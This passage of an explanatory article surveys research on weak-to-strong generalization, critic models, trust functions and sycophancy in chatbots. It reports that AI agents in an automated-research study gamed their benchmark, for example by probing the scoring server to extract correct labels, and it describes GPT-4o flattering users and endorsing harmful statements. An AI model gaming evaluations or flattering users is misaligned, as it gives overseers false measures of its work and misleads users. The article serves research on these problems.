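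where all three are average squared differences. Suppose a labeler scores essays with an average squared error of 10. Of this, 9 comes from quirks that the student can't reproduce and 1 from a fondness for long essays, which it can. The student that fits the labels best still misses them by 9, so its true error is at most 1. If it could also reproduce the quirks, the misfit would be zero and so would the guaranteed gain.

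The proof is mostly geometry. It treats each possible way of scoring essays as a point, with the squared distance between two points measuring how much they differ. The student can reach only some of the points, and training takes it to the reachable point closest to the labeler. Suppose the truth is reachable, and so is every point on the straight line between the student and the truth. Then the lines from the student to the labeler and to the truth must meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a small step towards the truth would bring the student closer to the labeler. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from labeler to truth is at least the squared distance from labeler to student plus the squared distance from student to truth.

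These conditions hold if developers train only the last layer of a network, some setting of that layer produces the correct answer, and there are plenty of labels. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification.

If the student cannot reproduce part of the truth, it may also lose correct information. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) describes two situations in which the weak labelers have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second, because in the second the student can reproduce the largest errors. The paper also gives two cases that are indistinguishable without correct labels. Training on the same labeler reduces the error by 3 in one case and increases it by 1 in the other.

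*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how a student model can correct a wrong label by learning from similar examples that are labeled correctly. In one example, the student learns from a rule that labels any review containing "incredible" as positive and any containing "horrible" as negative. The rule gets "an incredible waste of money" wrong. Suppose the student treats this review much like nine others that complain about wasted money, all correctly labeled negative. Calling all ten negative matches nine of the labels, while calling them all positive matches only one, so the student does better by calling them negative, which corrects the rule's mistake.

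This works only if the student detects the similarity. A student that just counts words can put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce the rule perfectly, including its errors. The neighbors also have to be labeled correctly, which wasn't the case for the poodles, because they were all labeled "cat".

Both accounts depend on the two models being different. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) attributes the harm to errors that fall where the models' internal representations overlap, because the student can reproduce those errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) looks at differences in the models' knowledge. A student with 60% accuracy might learn from a labeler with 70% accuracy and reach 75%, because each has knowledge that the other lacks.

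Limits on training can have the same effect as limits on what the student can represent. Moniri and Hassani (2025) proved in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student with suitable regularization, which usually means a penalty on large weights, can make up for a labeler that had too little. Early stopping can help for the same reason it did with mislabeled photographs. Oliveira and Paquette (2026) found in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* that in a simple network the student's error can shrink with the square of the labeler's, so cutting the labeler's error to a tenth can cut the student's to a hundredth. For other tasks or stopping times, the gain is smaller or disappears.

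None of these advantages is strictly necessary. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a labeler and a student that are both linear models with p coefficients, trained by the same rule until they fit their data exactly. If the student sees at least p weak labels, the labels determine every coefficient and the student becomes an exact copy of the labeler. With fewer labels, the student retains only part of what the labeler learned, and retains more in directions where the inputs vary a lot. If those directions carry most of the signal, the student loses more noise than signal.

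For illustration, suppose the true coefficients are 10 and 0, and the labeler has learned 10 and 5. The 5 is pure noise, in a direction where the inputs hardly vary. With made-up retention rates, the student might end up as follows:

| Number of weak labels | Share of each coefficient retained | Student's coefficients | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 30% and 10% | 3 and 0.5 | 49.25 |
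| Moderate | 90% and 20% | 9 and 1 | 2 |
| p or more | 100% and 100% | 10 and 5 | 25 |

The student misses most of the signal when it has too few labels and picks up the noise again when it has too many. Zeinalpour and Najafi call the scarce labels an "active bottleneck". If the inputs varied equally in every direction, the student would lose signal and noise at the same rate and could not improve. In a second model, where the student has more features than the labeler, the number of features can become the bottleneck instead, in which case more labels help.

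These theories mostly describe simple models that learn the task from the labels alone. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) points out that in that setting, the student can filter out the labeler's noise, but gaps in what the labeler can represent limit what the student learns. GPT-4, however, had already learned a lot about ethics and chess, so the weak labels mainly had to indicate which of its abilities to use.

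### Will a strong enough student learn the mistakes?

A Bayesian argument suggests that the improvement can't last. Suppose a student assigns probabilities to two explanations of its labels. The first is that they are true except for random mistakes 10% of the time, and the second is that they are whatever the weak model would answer. When the weak model gets a question wrong, its label has a probability of 0.1 under the first explanation and 1 under the second, so each mistake multiplies the odds in favor of the second by ten. Even if the student starts with odds of a million to one in favor of the first, six mistakes make the odds even, and a seventh makes them ten to one in favor of the second.

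On this view, a student powerful enough to represent the weak model should learn to copy it, given enough labels. Burns and colleagues agree for the case of unlimited data, where they expect plain fine-tuning to make the student imitate the weak model perfectly, for a PGR of zero.

But a stronger student doesn't necessarily have the right explanation for the labels. A labeler might switch between two theories, "every answer is yes" and "every answer is no", picking one at random for each question. A student might be able to represent both theories but not a labeler that switches between them. The student may need to be much stronger than the labeler to imitate it exactly.

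*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) provides the best evidence for the objection. It trained student language models to predict text from the outputs of teacher models. Students larger than their teachers could outperform them, but only with a limited amount of data. As the training text increased from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens (words or parts of words), the student's error eventually rose again until it matched the teacher's, as Zeinalpour and Najafi's theory predicts. But these students started from scratch, whereas GPT-4 already had knowledge from elsewhere, which could delay the decline.

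Larger students copied fewer mistakes, which shows that extra capability alone need not make a student more imitative. This is evidence against the objection but doesn't refute it, because the objection concerns what happens with enough labels. The experiments with easily copied errors suggest that imitation depends more on how readily the student can predict its labeler. Human labelers are therefore a harder case, because a model pretrained on human writing has already seen many of our typical mistakes. The odds against imitation would start much lower than a million to one.

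Imitation can also be a problem with ordinary amounts of data. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) used a small model, Falcon 7B, to teach GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate. Falcon's answers had the right style but contained factual errors. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. The team found that fine-tuning on such answers generally taught strong models the weak model's mistakes.

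To fix this, they showed the strong model a few of the weak answers as examples and had it answer the remaining training questions itself. GPT-3.5 copied the pirate style and named Paul Newman. The team then used the new answers as training labels. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also avoids direct imitation. It applies the difference between a better and a worse weak model to the strong model.

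Another proposed remedy, which follows from the Bayesian argument, is to treat each weak label as limited evidence and give later labels less and less weight, so that their total influence is capped. If the cap is low enough, the labels never provide enough evidence to make the student imitate the labeler. But the developers would have to decide in advance how much influence the labels should have.

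### Nine Claude agents try to close the gap

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods. The weak labeler and the student were small Qwen models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters respectively. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each agent had its own workspace, a vague suggestion of where to start, a forum for sharing results, and a server that returned the PGR of any predictions it submitted. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, which could invent new methods and submit as many predictions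 as they liked.

The study describes five of their methods in detail, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. The one that scored 0.93 starts with a form of coherence training, which searches the student's activations, without using labels, for a signal that stays consistent when the two responses swap places. The method then gives more weight to weak labels that agree with this signal, and finally adjusts the student to make its answers confident and consistent.

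A method called EM Posterior, which scored 0.78, is closer to the noise corrections described earlier. It estimates how reliable the weak labeler is on each kind of example and combines this with the student's own opinion. Suppose the weak label favors response A, the labeler is right 60% of the time on such examples, and the student gives A a probability of only 20%. By Bayes' rule, the new label gives A a probability of

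(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.27

so the student now trains towards B. The method then repeats the calculation with the newly trained student's opinions.

A third method, Overlap Density, scored 0.75. It keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels fit best with the student's representation, for instance because similar examples have the same label. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) had already built on the theory by Lang and colleagues to argue that students learn most from certain "overlap" examples.

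The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak labeler. On coding questions, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped solutions by which model had written them and figured out which groups were usually right. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best.

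The agents extracted correct labels from the server for the questions they were least sure about. If a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the weak labeler scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, then changing one answer moves the PGR by 0.005, and the direction of the change reveals the correct answer.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. According to Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. But even without tricks, the search used the correct labels indirectly, because the agents kept the methods that scored well on the test. If nobody had correct labels for a task, the search would have no such score to guide it.

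The methods' results on new tasks are therefore better evidence than the 0.97. The team applied two of the methods to mathematics and coding, adjusting the settings but not the methods themselves. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second reached 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in coding. It relied heavily on the student's initial predictions, which were much less accurate for code.

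The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which is within the margin of error. The full study identifies the method as EM Posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78, so the test doesn't show how the method with a PGR of 0.97 would have done. However, Anthropic's announcement and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe the tested method as the agents' most effective.

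Wen and colleagues blame the failure on the opinions they extracted from the model before training, which were too weak to correct many labels. In the calculation above, a student with no opinion would give A a 50% probability, and the new label would be 60%, as reliable as the labeler. They had asked the model to choose between A and B in a single word, and suspect that letting it reason first would have produced stronger opinions.

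## Detectors trained on known labeler errors

Developers can reward a model for correcting a wrong label only if they already know that the label is wrong. The weak-to-strong experiments mostly avoided this problem by leaving the student to work out which labels to ignore. Developers can instead collect confirmed errors and train a model to detect more of them. They can get these errors by planting them in good work, or by having the labeler answer questions from a field where correct answers already exist.

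### Planting bugs in code

In 2024, OpenAI used planted errors to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviewed computer code. ChatGPT's mistakes were becoming too subtle for the people who rated its answers, and CriticGPT was meant to point them out. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the training:

1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had caught it in a review.
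2. The contractor checks that an existing AI critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. AI critics write three critiques of the edited code. The same contractor rates them, partly on whether they mention the planted bug.
4. A reward model learns to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to earn high scores from it.

Planting bugs makes the ratings more reliable. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but agreed much more when they had a description of a known bug to check against. Critics trained only on unedited code did much worse. Because a critic could learn to recognize signs of editing instead of bugs, the team trained other models to tell edited code from unedited code. Small models struggled, so the edits left no obvious trace.

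CriticGPT found many more planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Contractors preferred AI critiques to the reviewers' critiques more than 80% of the time. Ordinary ChatGPT also outperformed the reviewers, but by a smaller margin. McAleese and colleagues estimate that matching CriticGPT without the special training would have required pretraining a model with about 30 times as much computing power.

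Planting a bug ensures a reward for finding it, even if ordinary reviewers might miss it. But the contractor knows for certain about only that bug and must judge any other problems a critique reports. In the earlier example, ChatGPT's function for averaging a sensor's last n readings might handle n = 0 correctly but give the wrong average when there are fewer than n readings. A contractor who hasn't noticed this removes the check for zero, so the function crashes when n = 0. A critique that reports the crash will get credit for it, but if it also reports the wrong average, the contractor may mark that as an invented problem.

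### Real bugs and invented ones

McAleese and colleagues also tested CriticGPT on bugs ChatGPT made by itself. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens only files in the folder "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's full path started with "/safedir". CriticGPT wrote that a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir-private", would also pass this check.

On natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time. The advantage was smaller than on planted bugs, and CriticGPT had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. The test used only bugs that a human rater had already caught, so it doesn't measure how well CriticGPT finds natural bugs that people miss.

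CriticGPT's developers ran it on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, they asked a person to review the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

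This suggests that a critic trained mostly on planted bugs can find labeling mistakes in other fields. But the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and reviewers may have accepted some false complaints. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), trainers sometimes made labeling mistakes after seeing problems a model had invented.

CriticGPT invented bugs less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people did. When contractors edited its critiques, the edited versions contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own critiques, and other contractors preferred them to unaided human critiques 60.4% of the time.

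Even a modest rate of invented bugs can make labels worse when most answers are sound. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers contain a serious bug, and the raters have called all 1,000 correct. A critic finds 40 of the 50 bugs but also invents a bug in 10% of the sound answers. If the raters accept every complaint, they correct 40 labels and spoil 95. This overcorrection raises the number of wrong labels from 50 to 105. If the critic invented bugs in only 2% of the sound answers, the number would fall from 50 to 29.

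Critics that found more real bugs also tended to invent more. To control this trade-off, the team generated 28 critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest total of

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticized

Suppose a critique of two passages scores 2.0 and a critique of five passages scores 1.4. A bonus of 0.1 per passage puts the shorter critique ahead, 2.2 to 1.9, while a bonus of 0.3 puts the longer one ahead, 2.9 to 2.6. McAleese and colleagues don't know which bonus would produce the best chatbot, because they never trained one on the improved labels.

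The team ran one experiment in which the correct verdict didn't depend on human judgment. Each pair of solutions to a hard programming contest problem included one that passed the official tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working solution and could not run the code. Critiques from an early critic made no significant difference to their accuracy. The team had generated many solutions to find ones that would fool people, but only one critique of each, and suspects that this imbalance explains the result. Even so, a critic may do well on bugs that contractors know how to plant and fail on those they find hard to judge.

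### Finding the right flaw

A model can also reject a bad answer for the wrong reason. If the reward depends only on the verdict, a model that rejects a false proof because of a harmless step gets the same reward as one that finds the real mistake.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other subjects. Experts confirmed which solutions were correct and described or located the errors in the rest. Some errors were models' own mistakes, and people or models inserted others on purpose. The team asked eight AI models from 2024 and 2025 to judge each solution and identify any flaw, and used another model to check whether that flaw matched the experts' description.

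On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the flaw. On medical questions, the best model correctly identified the flaw in 80.4% of flawed solutions, while a single clinician did so in 34.4%.

The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict about a computer program but gave a faulty reason. The best model identified the fault in 40.1% of them, and the expert baseline was 26.4%. Recchia and colleagues caution that experts often disagreed about these cases, so some may have no clear answer. If experts have trouble recognizing faulty reasons for a correct verdict, rewards for corrections will often go to corrections with faulty reasons.

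### Critiques from a weaker model

CriticGPT was about as capable as the model it reviewed. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, used a weaker critic. Their idea is that a weak model may give useful advice, such as "check the boundary case", on a question it can't answer.

A strong model answered a question, a weak one criticized the answer, and the strong one revised it. On a test of following precise instructions, this raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4 model from 61.6% to 72.1%. On hard science questions, accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%.

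It is unclear how much of this came from the critiques, because the comparison was with a model that didn't revise at all. Jin and colleagues also reused the worst critiques, where possible choosing ones that had led the model to change a right answer to a wrong one. With 16 attempts at each instruction-following task, the model succeeded at least once on 88.0% of tasks with these critiques, 90.8% with the ordinary critiques and 77.8% without revision. Most of the gain on that test may therefore come from having a second try. On the science questions, the worst critiques removed the benefit, with 83.3% success in 16 attempts compared with 83.8% without revision.

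The team then trained the strong model to work without the critic. They kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. They trained the model to assign each word of its original answer the probability it would have assigned after reading the critique. Accuracy on instructions rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. Accuracy on science rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six passes through the data, then fell to 39.3% after ten.

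The developers used the right answer to decide which critiques to keep, although the weak critic didn't need to know it. For questions without a trusted answer, the developers would need another way to filter out misleading critiques.

### Predicting when a labeler is right

Correct answers from one field may help to find wrong labels in another. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a small network that predicts whether a weak model's answer is right. The weak model is called the teacher because its answers become the student's training labels. The method works as follows:

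1. The teacher answers questions from a field with known answers, and the developers mark each answer right or wrong.
2. They record the teacher's internal activations at the end of each answer. For one teacher, this is a list of 1,024 numbers.
3. They train the small network, called a trust function, to predict from these numbers whether the answer is right. It produces a score between 0 and 1.
4. The teacher labels questions from a new field, and the trust function scores each label.
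5. The student trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

Confident learning flags a label when another model's prediction conflicts with it. A trust function instead checks the labeler's activations for signs of error. This can work even if the labeler expresses equal confidence in its right and wrong answers, because the activations may still differ.

Two metrics measure how well the scores separate right labels from wrong ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scores give an AUC of 0.5. Purity is the share of right labels among the labels the developers keep.

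| Field | Teacher | AUC | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.92 | 98% |
| Olympiad mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.83 | 69% |
| School competition mathematics | Gemma3-1B | 0.84 | 95% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.91 | 95% |

The most striking improvement was for a 13-billion-parameter student answering general-knowledge questions. Its teacher had only 1 billion parameters and an accuracy of 43.1%. The team compared several ways of choosing the same number of labels:

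| Labels used to train the student | Student's accuracy | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 0% |
| Teacher's labels, unfiltered | 74.7% | 12.2% |
| Labels the teacher was most confident about | 75.1% | 17.6% |
| Labels on which two weak teachers agreed | 76.7% | 39.2% |
| Labels chosen by a public reward model | 78.4% | 62.2% |
| Labels chosen by the trust function | 80.9% | 95.9% |
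| Correct labels | 81.2% | 100% |

The last column measures progress from the student's accuracy before training. PGR, which starts from the teacher's accuracy, would be about 83% for the unfiltered labels.

However, the 95.9% is probably too high. It averages five tests. The trust function's AUC was at least 0.996 on three of them (two from a set called ARC and one called OpenBookQA), but only 0.78 and 0.69 on the other two. The trust function was trained on about 100,000 training questions from MMLU, a large general-knowledge test. Some of those questions came from ARC and OpenBookQA, so the trust function had probably been trained on many of the "new" questions and their answers. The team attributes the trust function's success to the size of its training set.

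The mathematics results are better evidence. Qwen models sometimes improve in mathematics even with faulty rewards, so the team also tried a Llama student. They trained the trust function on grade-school problems and applied it to harder ones. The student's accuracy was 45.8% before training. Training on unfiltered labels reduced it to 43.0%, while training on filtered labels raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% reached with correct labels.

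In chess, the trust function filtered out wrong labels but also favored easier puzzles, which may be better for teaching a small student. To test whether this explained the gain from filtering, the team also trained students on random labels with the same mix of difficulty. Difficulty explained part of the gain for smaller students but none of it for a 14-billion-parameter student, which solved 35.9% of test puzzles with the matched labels, 38.1% with ordinary random labels and 44.1% with the filtered ones. That student reached 48.2% at the end of a chain in which each trained student taught a larger one.

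A trust function can fail completely when the kind of task changes. One trained on chess had an AUC of only 0.556 on multiple-choice questions, little better than guessing. Developers could catch this by checking a sample of labels from the new field. The team suggests keeping labels above a score threshold only if an upper bound on their error rate is low enough:

upper bound = error rate in the sample + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

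Here n is the number of checked labels above the threshold, and δ is the accepted risk that the true error rate exceeds the bound. If 3% of 500 such labels are wrong and δ is 5%, the bound is 0.03 + 0.055, or about 8.5%. In one test with a limit of 10%, this rule kept 16.1% of the labels. Trying many thresholds and choosing the best weakens the guarantee. The method also needs some correct labels from the new field, which may be hard to get.

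### When the student already knows

Developers can also ask whether the student needs the label at all. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, using science questions with known answers. On new questions, if it gave itself more than an 80% chance of being right, its own answer replaced the weak label. Otherwise the team kept the weak label, with a small adjustment towards the labels of similar questions:

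new label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × weighted average of the other labels

Such an adjustment can change a yes-or-no verdict only if the weak label gives "yes" a probability between about 44% and 56%.

Training on graded answers gives the student some basis for deciding when to overrule its labeler, which the confidence loss from the GPT-4 experiments lacks. With labels from a 1.8-billion-parameter model, the PGRs were:

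| Questions | All weak labels | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 45% | 59% | 71% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| Everyday situations | 21% | 21% | 45% |

Some of the improvement occurred even without choosing between labels. When the student learned to predict its own successes but trained on all the weak labels, its PGR on the science questions still rose to 64%. The graded science questions may have been useful training in themselves.

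The student's ability to predict its own limits also transferred unevenly. After training on one set of science questions, its predictions had an AUC of 0.89 on another set but 0.48 on grade-school mathematics, slightly worse than guessing. Training on mathematics questions raised the mathematics AUC to 0.69. Without such training, the student could replace good labels with its own mistakes.

### The labeler's accuracy and the student's error

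Li and Cai show that a less accurate labeler can produce a better student, because the student may be unable to reproduce some of the labeler's errors. Developers who pick the most accurate of several labelers may therefore not get the best student. The same may be true of developers who use trust functions, which rank labels by how likely they are to be right.

Labeler A, the essay labeler from the earlier example, has an average squared error of 10, but the student can reproduce only 1 of that. Labeler B has an error of only 4, but the student can reproduce all of it. The student therefore ends up with an error of 1 when trained on A's labels and 4 when trained on B's.

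The same applies to mixing their labels. Suppose their errors are unrelated, and developers give A's scores a weight of w and B's a weight of 1 − w. The mixed labels and the student then have these errors:

- mixed labels: 10w² + 4(1 − w)²
- student: w² + 4(1 − w)²

The most accurate mixture gives A a weight of 4/14, or about 0.29, and leaves the student with an error of about 2.12. The best mixture for the student gives A a weight of 0.8 and leaves an error of 0.8.

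Developers can't generally find the best weights from unlabeled data. Li and Cai describe two cases that look identical without correct labels, but the best weights for the two labelers are 5/8 and 3/8 in one case and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other. Some correct labels would let developers tell which weights are best. In Li and Cai's analysis, the number needed depends on how many labelers are being compared, not on how many features the student has. These results apply to students that learn linearly from their labels, such as a model with only its last layer trained, and may not hold for full fine-tuning.

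Purity has the same limitation as accuracy. If 5% of the filtered labels are wrong, the damage depends on whether the student can learn those errors. A trust function removes the errors it detects, so the remaining errors may have something in common, which would make them easier to learn.

### Errors that would pass the filter

A trust function models when a labeler errs, and it can make the student more accurate. The student never sees the function's scores and gets no reward for predicting them. It trains on the labels left after filtering, which are mostly right, so it has fewer of the labeler's mistakes to copy. Modelling a labeler therefore doesn't have to lead to imitation, as long as developers use the model to remove errors instead of rewarding the student for matching them.

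However, a filter that removes wrong labels doesn't replace them with correct ones. If the teacher calls every poodle a cat, even a perfect filter can only discard the poodles, and the student must then recognize them from what it learned in pretraining or from other dogs. The filter may also miss kinds of mistakes that didn't occur in the field where it was trained, especially if the teacher's activations look the same for false beliefs as for true ones.

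Developers can't record human labelers' activations, so a trust function for people would have to use other signals, such as how long they took or how they explained their answers. CriticGPT avoids this problem by examining the work itself, but it depends on people who can recognize the bugs.

Mistakes in the known answers matter most when they follow a pattern. In chess, about 5% of the moves that the trust function kept did not match the puzzle's official answer. The team checked these moves with Stockfish, a powerful chess program, and found that many were better. Replacing them all with the official answers made the students slightly worse. The trust function was trained on the same kind of answers, but it apparently did not learn to reject good alternatives.

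The code reviews would be harder because the senior reviewer misses some bugs. Suppose developers train a trust function using the senior reviewer's bug counts as the correct answers. For the code that averages sensor readings, they would mark the label "one bug" as right and the true count, "two bugs", as wrong. If the senior reviewer misses the same kind of bug in thousands of programs, the trust function could learn to keep the labels that leave it out and discard the ones that include it.

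## Training chatbots to disagree with mistaken users

Chatbot users are often labelers too. They may state an opinion in a question and then rate the answer. If mistaken users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, training on those ratings makes the chatbot sycophantic. To train against this, developers mostly use questions whose answers they already know, so they can tell when the user is wrong.

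### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Users complained that it flattered them too much. It also endorsed harmful and delusional statements, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Willison (2025) quotes the company's conclusion that the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

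A small increase in the weight of the thumbs reward can be enough to give a flattering answer a higher total reward than an honest one. Suppose the older reward is 0.6 higher for the honest answer and the thumbs reward is 1.0 higher for the flattering one. If the thumbs reward makes up 30% of the total, the honest answer leads by 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.12. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.04.

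OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the company had told its testers to focus on tone and style but had not mentioned sycophancy. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI launched it anyway because it did well in A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare the results. Those tests were a poor check on the new reward because they partly relied on the same thumbs ratings, so users who liked flattery would have approved of it in both training and testing.

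OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and describes a plan to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. OpenAI also concluded that it should test for behavior problems as it would for safety risks, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025). Long-term satisfaction is a better signal only if users eventually discover that an answer was wrong, and training on ratings can also make false answers more convincing.

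### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Newer models still give way to mistaken users, but some do so far more often than others. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026), Shapira, Cheng and Orgad gave difficult multiple-choice questions to two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and to the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6. The user suggested a wrong answer to the half of the questions that the model had got right by itself, and the right answer to the half it had got wrong. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 78%.

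Half of the suggestions were right, so these are not sycophancy rates. A model that adopted every right suggestion and no wrong ones would score 50%. Sonnet 5 must have adopted at least 56% of the wrong suggestions, even if it adopted all the right ones. Opus 5 must have rejected at least 58% of the right suggestions, even if it rejected all the wrong ones. Both models' rates may differ in everyday use, because the team chose wrong answers that another model found especially plausible.

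### How ratings produce sycophancy

Sycophancy often gets worse during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot with a reward model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces the problem to comparisons in which raters choose between an answer that agrees with a mistaken user and one that corrects the user. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

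Developers then train the chatbot to earn high rewards, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, this training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward, and β is larger when the penalty for drifting is weaker.

If a chatbot agrees with a false claim 20% of the time before this training, its odds of agreeing are 1 to 4. With β at 1, training multiplies those odds by 1.5, and the chatbot agrees 27% of the time. With β at 5, training multiplies them by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the chatbot agrees 65.5% of the time, which is more often than the raters preferred agreement. A chatbot that started at 0.1% would reach only about 0.8% with β at 5, so one that almost never agreed with the claim before training is fairly safe.

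Because real answers vary in reward, training increases agreement exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. If training is light, the answers with the higher average reward become more common, but heavier training can have the opposite effect.

For example, suppose all corrections have a reward of 0. Nine in ten agreeing answers are harmless and beat a correction 60% of the time. The other tenth endorse something dangerous and win only 1% of the time, so their reward is about −4.6. The average reward for agreeing is −0.09, so very light training slightly reduces agreement. With β at 1, however, the average of e^(βr) is 1.35 for agreeing answers and 1 for corrections, so agreement rises from 20% to 25%. The chatbot almost stops endorsing dangerous mistakes but endorses harmless ones more often than before.

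To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

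Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when users rate the answers to their own questions. The GPT-4o incident fits this conjecture because the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from users themselves, but OpenAI changed several other things in the same update.

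Once a model is sycophantic, the feedback may not correct it. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, analyze an idealized learner that can't tell approval from accuracy. Its agreeable answers earn approval, which it treats as evidence of accuracy, so it keeps agreeing.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement. In the first example it would be 0.41, which cancels the agreeing answer's advantage and leaves the chatbot at 20%. Of all the ways to prevent an increase, this one changes the result of ordinary training the least. The proposal is still theoretical, and it requires developers to know which users are wrong, because a penalty for agreeing with anyone would also penalize agreement with users who are right.

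### Teaching models to resist wrong suggestions

One of the simplest methods, from Jerry Wei and colleagues, trains a model on synthetic examples in which the user's opinion is irrelevant to the answer. Suppose a user asks whether "the plot was dull" is a positive or negative comment, and adds that they think it is positive. The label is "negative" whatever the user thinks, so a model that copies users' opinions gets some examples wrong.

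*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of training on three models with about 7 billion parameters each: LLaMA2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When the question included a wrong suggestion, training raised the models' accuracy from 7–12% to 20–24%. They scored 48–57% without the suggestion, so training recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

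Consistency training uses the model's own answers as labels. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, describe a version that works as follows:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question that contains no opinion.
2. The developers add a sentence in which the user says they prefer a particular wrong answer.
3. They train the model to give its original answer to the new prompt.

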